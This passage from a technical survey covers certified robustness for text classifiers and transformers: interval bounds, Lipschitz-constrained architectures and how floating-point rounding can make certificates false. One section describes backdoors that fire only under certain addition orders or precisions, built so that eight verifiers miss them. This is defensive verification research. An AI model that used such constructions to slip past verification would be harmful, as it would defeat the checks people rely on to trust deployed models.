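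A skip connection removes some of this freedom by fixing a at 1. The bound's half-width is then at least 1 whatever b is, even when the true half-width is 0.1. Some researchers therefore also change the architecture so that each layer has a small, known Lipschitz constant.

### Putting the bound in the loss

In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained text classifiers on a weighted sum:

(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over the perturbation set)

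The upper bound comes from interval bound propagation. Its rules are ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can reduce the bound like any other loss. The boxes around the words start as single points and grow to full size during training. Starting them at full size lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a model provably gets right for every input in the perturbation set.

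A convolutional network trained in the usual way had a certified accuracy of 0.1% on film reviews in which every word could change to a near-synonym. Training on the bound raised this to 74.2%. A search for harmful substitutions reduced this network's accuracy only to 75.0%, so the bounds were nearly tight. For a model that uses attention to compare two sentences, certified accuracy rose from 1.4% to 72.4%.

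The networks also learned a layer that moves the word vectors so that a box fits closely around each word's synonyms. Without this layer, certified accuracy on reviews never exceeded 52.2%. Training took two to four times as long as usual, and ordinary accuracy on reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

### ARC-Tran

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extended this approach to transformers that generate text. Its method, ARC-Tran, also covers edits that change a text's length. Duplicating a word shifts every later word, so ARC-Tran combines each word's vector with the vector for its new position.

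ARC-Tran computes attention as a running average, one token at a time. Let f be the average value so far and g the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores so far. A new token with score s and value v gets the weight p = σ(s − g), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the average becomes

(1 − p)f + pv

This gives the same result as ordinary attention but needs only the latest f and g, so an earlier technique for tracking edits in recurrent networks applies.

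Interval arithmetic loses precision here because p appears twice. Suppose f lies between 2 and 3, v between 4 and 6, and p between 0.2 and 0.8. Bounding the formula as written gives 1.2 to 7.2. ARC-Tran instead bounds two equivalent forms, f + p(v − f) and v + (1 − p)(f − v), and keeps the overlap. The two forms give 2.2 to 6.2 and 0.8 to 5.8, so the overlap is 2.2 to 5.8, compared with a true range of 2.4 to 5.4.

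The test model has one layer and two heads, and classifies film-review sentences. The permitted edits duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. There are few enough combinations to try them all, which gives the true worst-case accuracy.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | True worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| With randomly edited examples | 80.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
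| With edits chosen by an attack | 79.8% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| ARC-Tran | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

Compared with normal training, ARC-Tran raised certified accuracy by 56 points but true worst-case accuracy by only 9. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore came from making existing robustness provable. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. The model has no layer normalization.

### Text classifiers in 2026

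Another option is to penalize bounds on the model's derivatives. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) does this for the first and second derivatives of LSTM and convolutional classifiers. It reports a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that penalizes only first derivatives.

The printed guarantee does not explain this gain. It bounds the change in an output by the sum of a first-derivative term and a second-derivative term. The first term uses the largest slope anywhere in the region, so it is already a valid bound, and adding the second term only loosens it. For example, on the region from −1 to 1, x² changes by 0.25 when x moves from 0 to 0.5. The first term alone gives a bound of 1, and the full formula gives 1.25. The second term would help if the first used the slope at the starting point, which is 0 here, because the bound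 would then be exactly 0.25. The extra penalty may still produce smoother models that are easier to certify.

*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trains a full transformer, BERT-base, with a penalty on bounds on the sensitivity of each attention layer. On film reviews, its ordinary accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.1% for the standard model. Its accuracy under three word-substitution attacks was between 72.9% and 85.3%, up from 5.3–10.3%. The accuracies under attack are not certified.

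Training on a bound may also fail to tighten it for inputs longer than those used in training. Xie and Alanwar found this in recurrent models, where some parts of the state retain information over spans longer than a training document. They added to the training loss a bound that holds however many times a preceding passage is repeated. Small minGRU models then kept nearly all their certificates, with ordinary accuracy above 80% in every run. The accuracy of Mamba models fell below 78% in two of three runs.

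### Limiting sensitivity by design

If a classifier's scores have a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius at any input is at least

(lead of the top score) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of networks built around this formula, which needs only one forward pass per certificate. Most of these networks classify images, and many keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1.

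Transformers need further changes because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. One replacement scores tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key. According to Luo and colleagues, its constant depends on the length of the text but not on the size of the inputs. LipsFormer, a design from 2023, scores tokens by the angle between query and key. It also replaces layer normalization with a step that only subtracts the mean, and gives each residual branch a small weight. However, it does not limit the weight matrices during training.

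In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the norms of a transformer's weight matrices during training. They define a matrix's norm as the largest factor by which it can multiply the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's entries. After every training step, they bring each matrix's norm back towards a chosen cap, either by dividing the whole matrix by its norm or by shrinking mainly the directions that the matrix stretches most. They train with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum size, so they can prove that a suitable correction keeps the norm below the cap.

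The architecture also changes in four ways:

- The model has no layer normalization.
- The feed-forward layers use GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so that its constant is 1.
- Attention divides query–key products by the length n of the vectors instead of √n, and divides its output by 3.
- Each residual addition becomes a weighted average.

With N residual connections, the weighted average is

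(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x)

If the branch f has constant L, the connection has a constant of at most 1 + (L − 1)/N. For a branch with constant 1, this bound is 1, whereas ordinary addition gives a bound of 2. For a stack of 24 branches with constant 2, the bound is about 2.7, compared with 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, for ordinary addition.

The change to attention prevents a head from picking out a single word. The guarantee that attention has constant 1 holds only if the queries, keys and values have an RMS of at most 1. Every score then lies between −1 and 1, so no token can receive more than e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as another. Among 1,000 tokens, the largest possible share for one token is 0.7%.

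### Accuracy at each constant

The main experiments train models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly.

| Model | Cap on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 |
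| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 3.28 |

The constrained model that matches the ordinary one also used four times as much training text. A smaller model, trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a reported constant below 2. Its accuracy isn't comparable with the table because it chooses among far fewer characters than a token model does tokens.

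Even the constant of 10 certifies very little about individual predictions. It limits the RMS change over all the logits, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of that change could fall on two of them. If the embeddings change by an RMS of δ, the difference between two logits could change by up to 3,170δ. One token's lead of 3 over another is therefore guaranteed to remain only if δ is below about 0.001, while the embeddings themselves can have an RMS of up to 1.

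The constant of 10²⁶⁴ is so large mostly because of the calculation's limit on activations. With every matrix at the cap of 16, the limit can grow about 47-fold in each of 12 blocks, reaching 10²⁰, and the bound on attention's sensitivity grows with the square of that limit. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160. Ordinary text doesn't show the worst case, but the gap suggests that the limit is extremely loose. Tightening it would not be enough, because even with a proved RMS limit of 160 in every layer, the same formulas would allow a constant above 10¹⁰⁰.

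### Problems with the smaller constants

The published calculation has several weaknesses that matter most when the constant is small. It divides the feed-forward constant by 1.1289 a second time, although the rescaled GELU already accounts for that factor. This makes little difference to 10²⁶⁴ and changes the constant of 10 by at most about 6%.

Norm overshoot has a larger effect. With all norms at 1 and the model's final scale of 8, the constant would be at most 8. Newhouse and colleagues report that norms exceed the cap by around 10% in practice with the method used for this model. If every norm did so, the formulas would give a bound of about 12, so the published figure of 10 is valid only if the actual norms were lower.

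The proof for attention covers a single head, but the Shakespeare model has four. If a query has an RMS of 1 across all four heads but is nonzero in only one, its RMS in that head is 2. So if the cap applies to the whole query matrix and not to each head, an attention layer with norms of 1 can have a constant above 2 instead of 1. The Shakespeare result also needed a cap of around 2. If all the norms reached 2, the first attention connection alone would have a bound of 3.5, so the total bound can be below 2 only if the trained norms stayed well below the cap.

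### Is the lost accuracy inherent?

A model with a small constant can still be accurate. Dividing all the logits of the most accurate constrained model by 10²⁶⁴ would reduce its constant to 1 without changing the top token for any input, so its accuracy would stay the same. But the leads would shrink by the same factor, leaving the certified radius unchanged. It is hard to combine accuracy with a large lead relative to the constant.

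Some of the accuracy loss reported for certified training came from poor tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned image classifiers for ordinary and certified accuracy together and improved on published results for most methods. Simple networks can also have much smaller Lipschitz bounds without losing accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two feed-forward image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619.

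There is also evidence that loose bounds over-restrict models. Jia and colleagues trained a robust review classifier that was 86% accurate on its training data, while the normal model was 89% accurate on new reviews. Making the network larger did not help, but they suggest that tighter bounds or better optimization might.

SABR, one of the stronger methods that Kaulen and colleagues tested, trains with interval bounds over only a small box inside the perturbation set, around a point found by an attack. This training loss is not a sound bound, but a complete verifier checks the finished network. SABR generally did best where high ordinary accuracy was the priority, which suggests that requiring good interval bounds over the whole set can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Yet tighter bounds don't automatically improve training. The best current methods still use intervals, despite their looseness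 and the limits that Mirman and colleagues proved.

Theory gives a partial answer about what Lipschitz transformers can represent. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use residual branches that always push against the skip path. For a single number x, their feed-forward layer is

x − τw · ReLU(wx + b), with τw² at most 2

The layer's slope is 1 when the ReLU is off and 1 − τw² when it is on. Both values lie between −1 and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1, whereas the usual 1 + L rule could give 3. The attention layer has a similar structure. Its value matrix must equal the matrix used for the scores, and its step size must be small enough for the range of its inputs.

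Such models can provably approximate, as closely as desired, any function with Lipschitz constant 1 in the current token and any chosen Lipschitz constant C in the context. The theorem assumes a single output number and inputs from a closed, bounded region. It sets no limit on the model's size and doesn't show that training would find a model that achieves the approximation.

The theorem measures the distance between two contexts as the average distance that tokens must move to turn one into the other. Moving one of n tokens by a distance of 1 therefore changes the output by at most C/n, which is 0.01 when C = 10 and n = 1,000. If one word, such as "not", can reverse a function's answer, C must grow with the length of the text.

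The theorem also concerns a model's true constant, which may be much smaller than any constant a verifier can prove. The proof only requires the complete model to satisfy the constraint and doesn't individually limit the norms of the first and last linear maps, so multiplying the layers' constants could still give a large number. Furuya and colleagues add that the allowed step size in each attention layer depends on ranges that are hard to estimate precisely. Under its assumptions, the theorem therefore rules out a basic limit on what these models can represent, but accuracy could still fall when the constant must also be easy to certify. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

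## Do the bounds hold for the arithmetic that computers use?

The theorems behind certified bounds are about real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so one rounding changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. Bfloat16, a shorter format common in language models, keeps 8 binary digits, so one rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%.

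At that precision, some perturbation sets leave a coordinate with very few possible values. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. With ε = 0.0005, the radius in some of the GPT-2 tests, a coordinate near 0.1 would have only three possible values.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that rounding happens both in the verifier, which computes the bound, and in the network that the bound describes. Rounding in either one can make a certificate false.

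### Rounding in the verifier

The usual remedy for the verifier's own rounding errors is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up (outward rounding), so that the computed interval always contains the exact one.

Many published results don't use outward rounding. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed their tables in ordinary floating point, and say that their soundness proofs apply to real arithmetic. They also describe a version with outward rounding, but only for the softmax step. It encloses each exponential in a small interval, computes an interval for each of the K + 1 candidate ratios, and returns the smallest lower endpoint.

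In the earlier three-token example, the exact minimum was 3/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. The 2 is an exponential, and if the program can only bound it between 1.99 and 2.01, the denominator lies between 3.99 and 4.01. The program then returns 0.748, which is slightly loose but still a valid lower bound.

They checked this version on 361 score boxes and found no violations. Their verifier also certified 70 of 500 Fashion-MNIST images, and none of the 70 had a certified lead of 0.0001 or less, so rounding in the verifier probably didn't change the count. These checks aren't a proof, because the score intervals that enter the softmax step are still computed in ordinary floating point.

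### Why the order of addition matters

Outward rounding in the verifier doesn't settle what the network itself computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, trace the problem to the order of addition. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can store only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Therefore

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

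A neuron may add thousands of products. Parallel hardware splits the sum into parts and combines them in an order that depends on the device, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On some systems the order changes from run to run.

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the exact sum and the rounded sum computed in the verifier's order, but it may not cover rounded sums computed in other orders. If the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴, every step is exact, so its interval is the single number 2²⁴ + 2. A device that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately rounds each one away and gets 2²⁴, which is outside the interval.

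Backward linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness. For a sum of constants, backward bounds reduce to interval arithmetic, and zonotopes reduce to slightly wider intervals. Sorting the numbers first doesn't reliably find the extreme result either. Adding 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives 2²⁴ + 6, while the opposite order gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

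### Backdoors triggered by the hardware

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built backdoors into a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Each backdoor has a detector neuron that adds up a fixed list of numbers, which doesn't depend on the input image. Depending on the result, the classifier either works normally or gives wrong answers, which cuts its accuracy to 0.11%.

They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, the zonotope verifier DeepZ, and MIPVerify, which combines intervals with an exact optimizer. A verifier that covers every possible execution should certify none of the images. In the table, ω is 2²⁴ in single precision and 2⁵³ in double precision.

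| Detector | Numbers added | Configurations that missed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 15 groups, each adding ω in quarters, then 1, then −ω in quarters | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then ω, −ω | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 512 ones, then ω, −ω | 10 of 10 |

The precision backdoor activates when the network runs in a different precision from the verifier. The Order 3 backdoor activates only if the device adds ω very early. It shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantees, but none of the eight environments tested added ω early enough to activate it.

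The Order 1 backdoor did activate in practice. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the network had 98.11% accuracy on batches of ten images and 0.11% on single images. The verifiers detected this backdoor because their intervals for the left-to-right sum were wide enough to include the harmful result.

### Rounding as one more perturbation

A verifier doesn't have to find the worst order to get a sound bound. In a sum of n numbers, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. Each addition multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the largest relative rounding error. So the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most about

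(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

For the Order 3 detector, this formula allows a deviation of about 1,026 from the exact sum of 512. That range includes 0, the value that triggers the backdoor, so a verifier that used the formula could not have ruled out the backdoor. If the deployed precision is uncertain, u has to come from the coarsest format allowed.

The allowance for rounding error is much smaller for ordinary neurons. If a neuron adds 768 products whose absolute values total 50, the error in single precision is at most about 0.002, including the rounding of each product. An interval method can widen its range by that amount, and a zonotope method can add a new noise symbol for it.

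Murray treats rounding in a similar way for Lipschitz certificates. A network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold and give outputs a fixed distance apart. The method therefore keeps the exact network's constant L and separately bounds the rounding error over the whole perturbation set. If rounding can change the correct label's lead by at most D, the prediction is safe when

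computed lead > Lε + 2D

The factor of 2 allows for rounding at both the original input and the perturbed one.

Without the extra term, even a loose Lipschitz bound may not leave enough room for rounding. Murray tested this on a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions, and found false certificates for all three of its image classifiers. In single precision, these had ℓ2 radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around ordinary test images in single precision found no false certificates.

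The search did find false certificates after the weights were deliberately changed. In the digit classifier, Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors in single precision about a million times larger. The modified network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the similarly modified CIFAR-10 model, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

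Including the rounding term removed every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also removed few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a more precise run recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same models in single precision. Much of the loss therefore depends on how a method accounts for rounding. Murray's theory covers dense networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, cause no rounding, so it doesn't yet apply to softmax, GELU or layer normalization.

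### How rounding errors travel through a transformer

Once a rounding error has occurred, later layers treat it like any other change in their input. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, follows such errors through an attention head and bounds the relative error in its output by

[c₁ + κ_softmax · (1 + c₂ · κ_score)] · κ(V) · u

plus terms of order u². The factor κ_score compares the sizes of the queries and keys with the size of the scores. It is large when the products that make up the scores mostly cancel, because their rounding errors may not cancel. The factor κ_softmax measures how strongly the attention weights respond to changes in the scores, and κ(V) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the value matrix. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the software and hardware, and Baek doesn't give numbers for them.

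The printed bound can fail when there are more tokens than dimensions per head. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1 and receive almost equal attention. The output is close to zero, so even a tiny error in the attention weights can cause a large relative error in the output. But κ(V) is 1, and the other factors in the bound can stay moderate. The proof assumes that the output can't be small unless the smallest singular value is small, which is false here. A bound on the absolute error would avoid this problem.

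Normalization can magnify errors already in the residual stream. In bfloat16, 100.1 and 99.9 both round to 100. Layer normalization should turn the pair into 1 and −1, but after rounding it returns 0 and 0. RMS normalization returns 1 and 1 instead of 1.001 and 0.999, an error of only 0.1%.

*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares layer normalization and RMS normalization when one entry of the vector is far larger than the rest. Neither is always less sensitive to errors in its input. However, the rounding error from computing RMS normalization is always small relative to its output, while for layer normalization it depends on the size of the other entries.

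They also analyse the standard practice of subtracting the largest score from every score before taking exponentials in softmax, which prevents overflow. The subtraction at most quadruples the sensitivity to errors. Their error bound grows with the effective number of tokens, rather than the full length of the text, when a few tokens receive most of the attention. *LampAttention* (2026), a rounding analysis of a fast attention algorithm, assumes that rounding doesn't change which score is largest. A certificate would have to prove this, for example by showing that the top score's lead is more than twice the largest rounding error in any score.

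Each residual addition rounds the stream again. In bfloat16, rounding an entry between 64 and 128 can introduce an error of up to 0.25, so 24 additions can contribute an error of up to 6, not counting its effect on later branches.

Budzinskiy and colleagues find that the error bound for a whole transformer depends on how fast the residual stream grows as well as on the size of the weights, because rounding errors scale with the numbers being rounded. Scaling the matrices that write to the stream doesn't change the bound on relative error if the stream scales in proportion. Their experiments with GPT-2 support this, except where the scaling changes how the stream grows.

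These bounds can become very large over many blocks. Baek multiplies an early error by 1 + ρ for each later residual block, where ρ is the branch's largest slope and must be below 1. Baek acknowledges that this factor is an approximation and that the rigorous one is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and 24 blocks, the approximate factors multiply to about 17,000 and the rigorous ones to about 280 billion. Even with the approximate factors, the bound for a first error of 0.4% would grow to 66 times the size of the stream.

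In experiments on a small vision transformer, Baek multiplied a combined estimate of these sensitivities by the rounding error of the number format. On a logarithmic scale, the result had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured difference between low-precision and single-precision runs. But the data mix two formats whose rounding errors differ by a factor of eight, which could explain much of the correlation. In half-precision training, softmax sensitivity peaked 16 to 24 steps before the measured error did. The estimate may therefore be useful for monitoring, but it can't certify a limit because it leaves constants unspecified and neglects higher-order terms.

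### Should a certificate assume the worst about rounding?

Some AI safety researchers think that worst-case rounding bounds are hopeless for large models. Intervals already become extremely wide on tiny models, and a model such as Llama 3 405B, running in 8-bit floating point, rounds much more coarsely and over far more steps. They conclude that any guarantee has to assume that rounding errors are not adversarial. They consider this assumption reasonable but substantive, since an attacker who controlled the order of every sum might be able to push a model into dangerous behaviour.

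The existing bounds support their pessimism about scale. The earlier product of Lipschitz constants for twelve attention blocks was about 4 × 10⁴³ even with a favourable limit on the standard deviation, and multiplying any rounding error by that number gives a useless bound. Murray found no false certificates at ordinary radii, which suggests that rounding is usually harmless in normally trained networks, at least in small ones.

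But assuming the errors are harmless means trusting whoever produced the weights, as well as the hardware. In the backdoor experiments, the attacker chose the weights but did not tamper with the order of addition. An ordinary change in batch size was enough to activate the backdoor.

Other researchers want to keep the worst-case guarantee and restrict the arithmetic instead. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order unless they overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in absolute value, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 100,000 such products. Rounding then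 occurs only at known steps, such as when the program rescales a total. The order of addition no longer matters, but later layers can still magnify the remaining errors, so fixed-point arithmetic alone wouldn't make the bounds tight for a large model.

*Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) applies sound interval analysis inside zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let a company show that its model passed a certification procedure without revealing the weights. These proofs compute in a finite field, where whole-number arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime, so fractions have to be stored in fixed-point form. This loses more precision than usual, and Baluta and colleagues say that earlier protocols overlooked the resulting errors and could issue unsound certificates.

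Azkaban has its own sound interval rules for inner products and division. It proves robustness and individual fairness (that a model treats similar people alike) for feed-forward and convolutional networks, and it produces the fairness proofs up to 100 times as fast as the best earlier system. Azkaban corrects the certifier's arithmetic, so a company that runs the same model in floating point would presumably still need a separate bound on the model's rounding errors.
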